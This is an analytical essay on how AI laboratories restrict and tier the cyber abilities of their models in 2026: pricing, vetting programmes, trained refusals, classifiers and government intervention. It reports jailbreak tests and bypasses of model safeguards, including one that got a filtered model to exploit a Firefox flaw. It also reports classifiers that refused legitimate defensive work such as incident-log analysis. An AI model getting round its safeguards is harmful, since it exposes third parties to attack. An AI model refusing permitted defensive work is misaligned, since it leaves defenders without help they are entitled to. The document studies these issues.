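OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 at $10 and $50 per million tokens, the same as Fable 5. It was the first model OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. Astra would review code for security problems and write patches, but it would not write a proof-of-concept exploit, a small working attack that shows a flaw is real. The model was capable of writing one, since it scored 100% on ExploitBench with the safeguards off.

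Shortly before the launch, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features. OpenAI planned to loosen the limits over the following weeks for members of Daybreak, its programme for approved defenders.

OpenAI limits its models by running safeguards around them, as Anthropic does, and also by training the models themselves to refuse. An experiment in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) shows how much each method mattered for GPT-5.6 Sol, the main model before Astra. The company gave each version a set of advanced requests, such as getting past a login check or chaining several exploits, and counted how many it completed.

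Sol with every safeguard on completed 1.5% of these requests. Members of Daybreak's first level, Blue, use Sol without the surrounding safeguards, and that version completed 2.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI made by training Sol further and offers at a second level called Red, completed 95.0%. Removing the outer filter made almost no difference on these requests because Sol itself still refused them. OpenAI still recommends Blue for most defenders because the outer filter also blocks a lot of ordinary defensive work that Sol would otherwise do.

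The completion rate measures how often a model answers, not how well. The two models were much closer on OpenAI's tests of skill, so ordinary customers were mostly getting fewer answers rather than a less skilled model. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better at turning known flaws into exploits on one benchmark, ExploitGym. Sol did better on another, ExploitBench, under the standard limit of 300 turns, though the gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600. OpenAI also ran two tests of finding flaws and writing them up. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better when asked to find new flaws in current open-source software and show the worst those flaws could do. Sol did better when the software had a known flaw, which OpenAI thinks was because GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports.

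This arrangement falls between a filtered tier and a selectively trained one. The ability is in the weights, as it is with Fable 5, but so are the refusals, and OpenAI had to train another model to remove them. It is as if Intel had needed to redesign the chip to reconnect the floating-point unit. The refusals arguably make GPT-5.6 Sol a damaged good, because OpenAI added them deliberately and they presumably don't reduce the cost of each answer. Sol's lack of the extra exploit training does not, because a seller doesn't damage a product by leaving out a possible improvement.

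Astra can also refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users OpenAI has flagged as possibly high-risk, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Two customers may therefore pay the same price for a model with the same name and get different amounts of help. Intel, by contrast, could not weaken a chip after seeing how its owner used it.

OpenAI followed with GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) describes it as a version of Astra, and OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says it was trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the scope researchers set. It is available through Daybreak. Google's cyber model is a version of Gemini Flash, its faster and cheaper line, so a specialised cyber tier need not be a laboratory's largest model with the filters taken off.

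GPT-6.2 arrived twelve days after GPT-6 Cyber, with tighter safeguards that also restrict some legitimate research into vulnerabilities. Riley reports that OpenAI would work on bringing the new models to Daybreak. So at launch Daybreak members had no fuller version of GPT-6.2, and those who needed one had to stay with the previous generation. A limited version cannot sort customers unless a full version is also available, so these restrictions are hard to explain as price discrimination.

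### The tiers and their prices

The table lists the main tiers as of late November 2026, along with the earlier models that introduced each design. Prices, where known, are in dollars per million tokens read and written.

| Tier | What is missing | How the laboratory holds it back | Price | Who may buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Little in the customer's approved field | Some filters lifted | $10 / $50 | Vetted organisations |
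| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Little in the customer's approved field | Some filters lifted | From $8 / $40 | Vetted cyber defenders and life scientists |
| Claude Fable 5 | Most cyber, biology and chemistry help at launch | Classifiers, with fallback to Opus 4.8 | $10 / $50 | General public |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Flagged cyber and biology help | Classifiers, with fallback to Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 | $8 / $40 | General public |
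| Claude Opus 5 | Some skill at writing exploits, and help with attacks | No deliberate cyber training, plus lighter classifiers | $5 / $25 | General public, with fewer limits for verified security teams |
| GPT-6 Astra | Exploit writing and other advanced cyber work | Trained refusals and surrounding safeguards | $10 / $50 | General public |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Higher-risk cyber help | Tighter safeguards | $8 / $40 | General public |
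| GPT-6.2 Sol | Higher-risk cyber help and some general ability | Tighter safeguards on a cheaper model | $2 / $10 | General public |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber | Little in cybersecurity | Extra training and fewer refusals | – | Approved Daybreak members |

Intel sold its disabled chip as the cheaper option. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also have abilities held back, but they are their makers' flagship models for the general public and are priced accordingly. Astra launched in September at the price Anthropic was charging for Fable 5, and in November both companies cut their prices to $8 and $40 within about a week of each other. The two companies seem to be competing for the large majority of customers who never ask for an exploit, and those customers have no reason to expect a discount because of a cyber filter.

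Making a model smaller or leaving a gap in its training has not kept dangerous abilities out of the cheaper tiers for long. Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5, a tier below Fable 5.2, for most everyday work. Without its safeguards, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on the CyScenarioBench cyber test, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had restricted to a small set of vetted organisations. Anthropic now filters the cheaper models too, and takes applications from security teams for access to the advanced cyber abilities of Opus 5.5 and even Sonnet 5.5.

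Anthropic charges more for the same weights when they run faster. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a fast mode that produces tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly for $16 and $80, double the standard price. Fast mode costs the same on both models, and customers cleared to work on exploits pay nothing extra for that access.

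## Sorting customers by price and sorting them by vetting

Intel sold the floating-point unit to anyone who would pay more for it. If this put a customer in the wrong tier, such as an engineer who made do with an SX, Intel earned a smaller margin and nobody else suffered. A laboratory whose model can break into computer networks has to worry about selling access to the wrong person, and a high price does little to prevent that.

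A seller who makes a sale at $560 learns that the product is worth at least that much to the buyer, but not what the buyer will do with it. Some people who mean harm will pay a great deal. A criminal gang can recover the price from its first ransom, and the amount may be trivial to an intelligence service. AI laboratories have already had such customers. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* reported in April 2026 that criminals had used AI models to automate ransom negotiations, and that China had used Anthropic's models to automate a spying campaign against 30 organisations.

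The damage also falls on the network's owner, who took no part in the sale. A seller that sets its price to maximise profit has no reason to consider that damage unless it expects lawsuits, new laws or bad publicity.

### An attacker among the engineers

Suppose that in the invented chip market of 40 engineers and 60 office users, the feature missing from the limited chip is also the dangerous one. An attacker values that feature at $5,000 and would cause expected harm of $50,000 with it. The full chip costs $560, so the attacker buys one and gains $4,440.

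To keep the attacker out by price alone, the seller would have to charge more than $5,000. No engineer will pay more than $600, so all forty would switch to the limited chip. Pricing out the attacker therefore has the same effect as taking the full chip off the market.

The seller could instead keep the price at $560 and check everyone who asks for the full chip. Suppose the check stops 90% of attackers and wrongly refuses 10% of engineers. Expected harm falls to $5,000. The four refused engineers buy the limited chip, which earns the seller $160 instead of the $460 it earns on a full chip. The seller therefore loses $1,200 in margin, before the cost of the checks.

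The table compares the three policies. The total is profit plus buyers' gain minus harm, and it leaves out what the attacker pays and gains.

| Policy | Seller's profit | Buyers' gain | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full chip at $560 for anyone | $28,000 | $1,600 | $50,000 | −$20,400 |
| Full chip above $5,000 | $16,000 | $1,600 | $0 | $17,600 |
| Full chip at $560 after vetting | $26,800 | $1,600 | $5,000 | $23,400 |

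Vetting is the best option here if the checks cost less than $5,800 in total. If they stopped fewer than about 78% of attackers, withdrawing the full chip would be better, even if the checks were free. If the expected harm were below about $1,300, vetting would cost more in lost margin than it saved, which is why background checks on buyers of the 487SX would not have been worthwhile.

Left to itself, the seller would choose open sale, which earns it the most but is the worst of the three policies. But if it expected to bear even 4% of the harm, vetting would save it $1,800. That is more than the margin it would lose on the four engineers and probably on the attacker, though it leaves little to pay for the checks.

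The example understates the harm vetting can do. The refused engineers lose nothing, because the seller set its prices so that they would be equally happy with either chip. In other cases, a wrongful refusal can harm both the customer and third parties. If a hospital's security team can't get a strong model, it may leave holes in the hospital's network, and patients could suffer.

### Whether a high price stops casual misuse

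One could object that price still keeps out people who are merely curious or mischievous. Someone who would pay at most $300 for the dangerous feature won't buy it at $560, and such people may far outnumber determined attackers.

This is true, but how much an attacker will pay is a poor guide to how much damage they will do. A person with a grudge and little money can wreck a network as thoroughly as a gang that expects a ransom. The comparison with a $560 chip also exaggerates the price barrier, since $40 buys about 750,000 words of output from Claude Mythos 5.2.

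Charging a large entry fee instead would be hardest on defenders with small budgets, such as water utilities and the volunteers who maintain open-source software. The laboratories have done the opposite. Anthropic gave the first organisations with access to Mythos Preview up to $100 million in usage credits. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) announced a $1 billion commitment to subsidised access, training and support for defenders of essential services. Once a laboratory has vetted its customers, it can cut the price without letting in more attackers.

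Payment can also be part of the vetting. Anthropic and OpenAI both require individuals who apply for fuller access to have a paid plan, and a billing record is probably some evidence that the applicant is a real person. The amount paid hardly matters for this purpose.

### Structured and differential access

Intel could not have vetted its customers effectively, because an approved engineer could resell the chip to anyone. But a laboratory that hosts its model can approve customers individually, monitor what they do with it and end their access.

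*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) built a general case for AI deployment on this feature of hosted software. AI researchers had mostly been debating how much of their work to publish. Shevlane pointed out that AI software is also a tool, which people can use without holding a copy. A developer can then offer the safe uses and withhold the dangerous ones, if it can restrict how people use the system and stop them from undoing the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. Both are easier when the system runs in the cloud than when it runs on a user's own machine.

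Shevlane's argument explains how a developer can keep control, but the developer still has to decide who gets access to what. For cybersecurity, *Asymmetry by Design* (Ee, Covino, Labrador and colleagues, 2025) proposes "differential access", in which developers shape access to cyber abilities to favour defenders. Its three approaches become stricter as the ability becomes more dangerous. Under "Promote Access", developers make an ability widely available and encourage defenders to use it. Under "Manage Access", they match the ability to the user, and under "Deny by Default", they withhold it from nearly everyone. Even the strictest approach would give defenders priority, because attackers will eventually get something similar and defenders need time to prepare.

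The case for differential access therefore depends on how long the head start lasts and how well defenders use it. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as strong as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months. Its first partners had already used the model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). But finding a flaw protects no one until it is fixed, and the company said that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws had become the bottleneck.

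OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives a more practical reason for checking the user. A request to find vulnerabilities in some code looks the same whether the code's owner or a thief sends it. A classifier given only the request must therefore either block many honest users or let through many dishonest ones. Information about who is asking, and why, can distinguish them.

### Anthropic's programmes

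When Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026, it chose the customers itself. It gave more than 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview so they could scan their own code and open-source software. It named eleven of them as partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

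Anthropic chose its partners largely by how much harm an attack on their code could do. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to allocate a scarce defensive tool, but it excludes nearly everyone, and Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations spent two months lobbying the company for access.

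In August Anthropic introduced a way to use Claude Mythos 5 that requires less trust in the user. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes Claude Security, a service that lets business customers have the model scan their code. They receive a list of flaws and suggested patches, but they cannot give the model instructions, so they cannot ask it for an exploit. The list still shows where the flaws are, so it is important that customers scan only code they own.

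Anthropic widened direct access in October by adding Mythos to its Cyber Verification Program, which already loosened the safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models for approved security workers. It also divided the programme into three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Most users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
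| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Penetration testing and exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Attack tests on systems such as power grids, aircraft controls and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 | None |

Six months after Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a few dozen organisations, an independent bug hunter could apply for access to a newer Mythos model by submitting a passport, a selfie and a description of the work. The version they would get still blocks some attack work, which is one reason Anthropic can approve such people in days.

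Red Team Access has stricter evidence requirements. A testing firm can submit a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm with neither must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two testers with certificates in offensive security. It must also publish information about its services and supply a recent client reference, contract or test report. These documents are good evidence that a firm exists and knows how to break into systems, but weaker evidence of its intentions, since a skilled attacker could earn the same certificates.

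Anthropic therefore continues to sort customers after admitting them. It retains their data by default to look for misuse and can narrow or withdraw access at any time. It forbids extortion, mass destruction of data and several other activities in every tier. Organisations must attest to security measures such as multi-factor login and replacing the keys their software uses at least every seven days. An approved account would be valuable to a thief, and vetting its owner does little to prevent misuse by someone else.

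Biologists had to wait longer. In August Anthropic still limited biology and chemistry researchers to its Opus models, although it had enrolled the first participants in an access programme it was building with the US government. That programme became the Life Sciences Verification Program. IntuitionLabs (2026) described it in September as invitation-only, but researchers can now apply for Mythos 5.2. A laboratory that studies both biological viruses and malware would need approval from both programmes.

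### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI started from the customer's identity. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and expanded it in April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Anthropic was then admitting about 40 organisations to Mythos Preview. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues for objective criteria and automated checks, so that the company does not have to decide case by case who deserves to defend themselves. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, was blunter in Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026): "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers".

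In practice OpenAI admitted people gradually too. At first it limited GPT-5.4-Cyber, the version with fewer restrictions, to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. The programme is now part of Daybreak. By September OpenAI had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces (groups of accounts that an organisation manages together).

Individuals can apply for Daybreak Blue, the lower level. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, OpenAI checks a government identity document, other signs that the applicant is genuine, and the condition of the applicant's device. Members also need a physical security key, which is much harder to steal over the internet than a password.

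Only organisations can apply for Daybreak Red, and they need further approval for GPT-6 Cyber. Red members can now also use GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol with fewer refusals, while Blue members still get the ordinary safeguards on both.

OpenAI states that a contract or purchase alone does not guarantee access to Daybreak, so a large customer can't get in just by paying more, as the attacker did in the invented market. Under OpenAI's terms, a customer that breaks the rules must also cover OpenAI's costs from any resulting third-party claims, and the usual cap on the customer's liability does not apply. This gives an established testing firm a strong reason to control its staff, but it would not worry a criminal who had applied under a false name.

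The companies' approaches have since become more alike. Both now let individuals into a lower tier after an identity check and keep the upper tiers for organisations that can justify offensive work. Neither can easily measure its errors, because a laboratory doesn't know how many of the applicants it refused were honest and may never learn about an approved customer who misuses the model carefully. The 90% and 10% figures in the invented market are only illustrations.

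### Governments and borders

The US government has become more involved in these decisions. Anthropic briefed the Commerce Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency on Mythos Preview around its release in April. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to official AI testing institutes in the United States and Britain for evaluation, SecurityBrief Asia reported, but was not yet offering it to US agencies for their own use.

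In June the government used an export-control directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their release. Even Glasswing partners, which had passed Anthropic's vetting, lost both models on 12 June, according to Red Hot Cyber, including organisations that were using them to defend critical infrastructure. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations with the government's approval.

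Anthropic and the US government now work together to review every application for Specialized Access, although existing Glasswing members move to that tier without a new review for current models. The government therefore has a say in which power companies and banks, including foreign ones, can use the fullest version. Anthropic says it is working with the government to admit more organisations in the US and abroad.

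An applicant's country can matter in the lower tiers too. Anthropic considers the local legal environment, the risk that someone will divert the model's abilities, and the risk that an authority could compel access. An honest company could fail on the last point because of the laws where it operates. OpenAI's terms forbid helping sanctioned entities, and its $1 billion in support starts in the United States and will later extend to partner countries.

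### Who is left out

Independent researchers can't apply for either company's tier for offensive work, however good they are. A new testing firm may have to wait a year to meet Anthropic's requirements. For security companies, approval covers only work on their own systems. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service they offer to clients, and it does not yet accept applications for products in which clients can prompt the model themselves. A firm with access may therefore have an advantage over one without it, which is why Axios called the laboratories kingmakers.

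The two companies also treat some customers differently. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police, because these organisations might pass the abilities on or use them for other purposes. OpenAI lists defence and law enforcement organisations among those already using Daybreak, and its separate terms for government work forbid offensive operations.

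Even a simple identity check can go wrong. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company said that Anthropic's programme accepted them immediately, but OpenAI's turned them down after the identity check had succeeded. The researcher suspected a bug, and support staff said they had no way to escalate the case.

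## Whether a limited tier reduces misuse

An attacker who fails Anthropic's vetting can still buy access to Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, or download another developer's model. Whether limiting the public tier reduces misuse depends on how much of the dangerous ability the limit removes, how hard the limit is to get around, and what else the attacker could use.

A little algebra shows how these combine. Suppose the full version is worth F to an attacker, the limited version L and the best substitute S, each after paying for it, and F is the largest. Getting around the limit costs the attacker b in time, money and risk. An attacker who could have had F must now settle for whichever is largest of L, S and F − b. The limit therefore reduces the attacker's gain by

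min(F − L, F − S, b)

which means the smallest of the three amounts. F − S is the model's uplift, the extra help it gives beyond what the attacker could get elsewhere.

Suppose the full version is worth $5,000 to an attacker, the limited version $1,000 and a free open-weight model $4,000, and jailbreaking the limited version to get full capability takes $3,000 worth of effort. The limit costs this attacker only $1,000, because they can switch to the free model. Making the jailbreak twice as hard wouldn't change that. If the free model were worth only $500, the attacker would jailbreak the limited version instead. The limit would then cost them $3,000, and a stronger filter would raise that cost. Nobody knows these amounts for real attackers, and a victim can lose far more than an attacker gains. But tests and incidents from 2026 give some idea of whether attackers lose least by using the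 limited version, jailbreaking it or switching to a free model.

### Leaving hacking out of the training

Claude Opus 5, which had no deliberate cyber training, is the best available test of whether a laboratory can separate hacking ability from a model's other abilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model compares it with Mythos 5 and with its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Anthropic ran the tests for this comparison with the safeguards off, so they measure what the models can do rather than what a customer would get.

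| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where it took full control | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147: attempts with at least partial success | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox 147: attempts that produced a working exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
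| CyScenarioBench: challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

OSS-Fuzz gives the model fully patched open-source software and no hints about where a flaw might be. The Firefox test starts from known crashes in an old version of the browser, and ExploitBench starts from 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. CyScenarioBench requires a whole attack with many steps that depend on each other.

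Opus 5 fell behind Mythos 5 mainly at exploiting flaws, producing 131 working Firefox exploits in 250 attempts, compared with 221 for Mythos 5. Opus 5's lack of deliberate cyber training may not be the cause of this apparent partial separation. The two are different models, and Mythos 5 might have led on exploits even if Anthropic had trained both the same way. General improvement also raised Opus 5's skill far more than omitting the training reduced it, since Opus 5 wrote about six times as many Firefox exploits as Opus 4.8, which had no deliberate cyber training either.

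The UK AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, found an even smaller gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5. It tested early versions of Opus 5 on three simulated company and industrial networks. In one, Opus 5 completed the whole attack in 8 of 10 attempts, comparable to Mythos 5. In a second, which had some basic defences, it reached step 22 of 23, one further than any earlier model, although it completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5. Neither model finished the third, an industrial control system. The institute judged the two similarly capable of attacking small, weakly secured company networks once they had a way in. The simulations did not include defenders responding to the attacks.

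The results differ from Anthropic's partly because the institute builds its networks with common weaknesses, such as outdated software and reused passwords. An intruder who finds a reused password has little need for a new exploit. So whatever abilities Opus 5 lacked, their absence probably protected well-maintained software such as Firefox more than it protected a small firm with poor security.

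The gap also closed quickly. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners on 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), and the cheaper Opus 5.5 has since scored higher on CyScenarioBench.

A laboratory could go further and remove dangerous material from the text a model first learns from. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The models lacked the dangerous knowledge but did as well on unrelated tasks as models trained on unfiltered text. They also resisted relearning it during further training on up to 300 million tokens of such material. Filtering would be most useful for open-weight models, because their users can retrain them. But the filtered models could still use the missing information if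 it was supplied with a request, for example through a search tool.

Filtering works well for knowledge contained in identifiable documents, but less well for hacking, because much of the skill comes from understanding ordinary code. It may also become less effective for biology. Anthropic tested whether its models could predict how genetic changes affect the assembly of the outer shell of a simple virus used to deliver gene therapies. Its Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models by reasoning about the biology, even though Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task.

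### How well Fable 5's filters hold

Fable 5 doesn't depend on this kind of separation, so the tests that matter are attempts to get past its safeguards.

When nobody tried to evade the classifiers, they stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on Anthropic's offensive cyber tests. An outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of the partner's single-message requests for help with attacks. Anthropic also ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. More than 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. SC Media reported that a private bounty had drawn 2,000 submissions and no jailbreaks.

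Other testers got further. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak during a brief initial test. SC Media reported that Trajectory Labs, a testing company, put Fable's safeguards on the weaker Opus 4.8 and got it to exploit a Firefox flaw after five days. A second company, 10a Labs, spent 20 hours trying to make Opus 4.8 with the same safeguards write ransomware and failed.

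The filters on Opus 5 are closely related to Fable's, and tests gave similar results. Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours on them and completed one of the example tasks, using a method that Anthropic did not expect to work readily on others. 10a Labs completed none in 16 hours. An automated attacker from Gray Swan, another testing company, also completed none after 150 attempts at each task.

These results are good and put b well above zero, but they don't show that b is large for every attacker. A thousand hours is about six months of full-time work for one person, or a month for a gang of six, and an intelligence service could put in many more hours. Bounty hunters may also hold back a technique that would sell for more elsewhere.

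On the other hand, real attackers have to worry about getting caught, unlike bounty hunters. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days partly to spot attacks spread over many requests. It thinks preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, so it aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. In the formula, that means raising b above what most attackers stand to gain.

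### The suspension of June 2026

The US government issued its export-control directive of June 2026 because it judged that Fable 5's filter was not good enough. The directive, which Anthropic received on 12 June, barred the company from giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign national. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality at login, so it shut off both models for everyone.

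The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including its small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5.

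The researchers and Anthropic therefore disagreed about which quantity in the formula matters. The researchers had shown that b was low for at least one kind of request. Anthropic replied that F − S was zero for that kind of request, because an attacker could have got the same help from models that the government had left on sale. If both were right, the filter had failed without giving an attacker anything new. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos, but its tests can't rule out that someone could have extended the technique to harder problems.

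Anthropic objected that if every model with a narrow jailbreak were recalled, nearly all new releases would stop. It also complained that the government had given no details of the security concern in its letter. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher whom Kahn quotes, thought the company had brought the order on itself by describing its product as a munition, because "eventually a government takes you at your word". His criticism has some merit. When a laboratory advertises a public model as a dangerous one behind a filter, any hole in the filter looks like a way to reach the dangerous model, even if it only lets users do things that Haiku can do.

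Mythos 5, the fuller version, came back first. On 26 June the Commerce Department sent a letter clearing it for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure organisations. Fortune (2026) reported that the letter did not mention any change for Fable 5. This order makes sense because the government doubted the filter, and it didn't need the filter to prevent misuse by the approved users of Mythos 5. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

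By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine programming. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic also made several commitments to the government, some of which continued work the two were already doing. When a model significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, Anthropic will give officials early access to the model and its safeguards, and provide staff to help them run tests. The company will quickly report serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share its threat reports before publication, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. It promised to work towards a voluntary security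 standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks, because there was no agreement on how severe a jailbreak must be to justify a recall. The scale scores each jailbreak on how much it lets attackers do beyond what their existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily attackers could learn of it. If the first score is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is classed as informational.

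One of its examples is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw then would have rated as serious, but it would score zero today because every security scanner already detects the flaw. A model's behaviour can thus become less dangerous without any change to the model, because the alternatives have improved.

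### Open models and resold access

The alternatives are already good enough for a lot of crime. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers were using software meant for authorised security tests, which lets an AI model carry out an attack step by step. The NCSC attributed the attackers' low costs largely to combining this software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

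These two sources let attackers avoid different protections. An open-weight model runs on the attacker's own computers, where no laboratory can monitor it or switch it off, and the attacker can train away its refusals. A reseller passes requests to a hosted model through somebody else's account. The laboratory's classifiers still check those requests, but the laboratory doesn't know who is sending them, and when it bans the account, the reseller can move customers to another.

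The attacks the NCSC saw didn't require a very strong model. None exploited a new weakness, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them. AI made the work faster, cheaper and more thorough. Artex, the best-known of the tools, was reportedly used to breach the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

This fits an earlier NCSC forecast for the years to 2027. The centre expected AI to improve existing attack methods more than to create new ones. It thought only highly capable states would use AI's full potential in advanced operations, while most other groups would use or adapt commercial and open-source models.

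For this everyday kind of attack, S is close to F and a filter on Fable 5 achieves little, because attackers who mostly look for old flaws and forgotten passwords don't need the exploit-writing skill that separates Mythos 5 from lesser models. The limits matter more for attacks on well-defended targets, where an attacker needs a flaw nobody has found before and the strongest models have an advantage.

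The NCSC's account could also mean that the filters work. Perhaps some of these attackers turned to open models because hosted ones refused to help them. If so, the limits have pushed them towards weaker tools, and the attacks would otherwise have been worse. The centre doesn't report what the attackers tried first, so its account doesn't settle this. They may simply have preferred a cheap model that keeps no records.

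How long the advantage at the top lasts depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up. The best open-weight models are Chinese and are some months behind the leading hosted models in general ability. They could be further behind in hacking if their developers train less on it, or closer, since Opus 5 picked up much of the skill without special training. If Anthropic's June forecast is right, many other companies will have models as strong as Mythos Preview sometime between December 2026 and June 2027. If even one of them publishes its model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, and no government order can recall the model the way the June directive recalled Fable 5.

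### What the limits cost defenders

In July 2026, someone used an autonomous AI system to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download. Over a weekend, the intruder stole credentials and moved through several of the company's internal systems. The security team wanted AI to help reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first tried leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests, which contained large amounts of real attack code. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Fortune (2026) adds that the model that failed came from a leading US company, which Hugging Face did not name.

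Laboratories don't necessarily mean to block such work. Anthropic's published rules for Fable 5, from the same month, list log analysis, incident response and taking malware apart as harmless uses that its classifiers should allow. But a log of an attack is full of attack commands, so a classifier can easily mistake a request to analyze the log for an attempt to carry out an attack. Since the provider is unknown, the case shows a weakness in hosted safeguards generally, not necessarily in Fable's.

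Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose a capable model they could run themselves and to have it ready before an incident. It wrote that it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models. Running GLM-5.2 locally also kept the attack data and the stolen credentials on the company's own systems. Some firms would prefer a local model for that reason even if no hosted model refused their requests.

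Because attackers are rare, even an accurate classifier will flag some honest requests, and these can outnumber the malicious ones it catches. As a made-up example, suppose 1,000 of one million requests about cybersecurity are malicious. A classifier that catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones will stop 990 malicious requests and 19,980 honest ones, so about 95% of the requests it flags will be harmless.

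Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a slightly disguised harmful request is still likely to be caught. It made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than before. Because of the margin, many jailbreaks unlock only requests that were harmless to begin with. Anthropic says this was true of the jailbreaks reported by the end of June.

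Some of that margin was unnecessary. In late July, Anthropic put lighter classifiers on Opus 5 that allow searches for flaws in source code. They blocked much less defensive programming than Fable 5's classifiers and still caught nearly the same share of harmful requests. Fable 5's extra caution had hindered defenders for several weeks while adding little safety, although Anthropic could hardly have known exactly how much margin it needed before it saw real traffic.

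Trusted access should relieve the defenders who need help most, but only if they apply in time. Even for its fastest tier, Anthropic now aims to decide within two days, and the attack on Hugging Face took a weekend. A security team that applies during a break-in may therefore get access too late, while an attacker whose request is blocked can try again later.

### Delaying harm and preventing it

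If attackers can get an equivalent model six months later, limiting today's model only delays their attacks, unless something else changes in the meantime.

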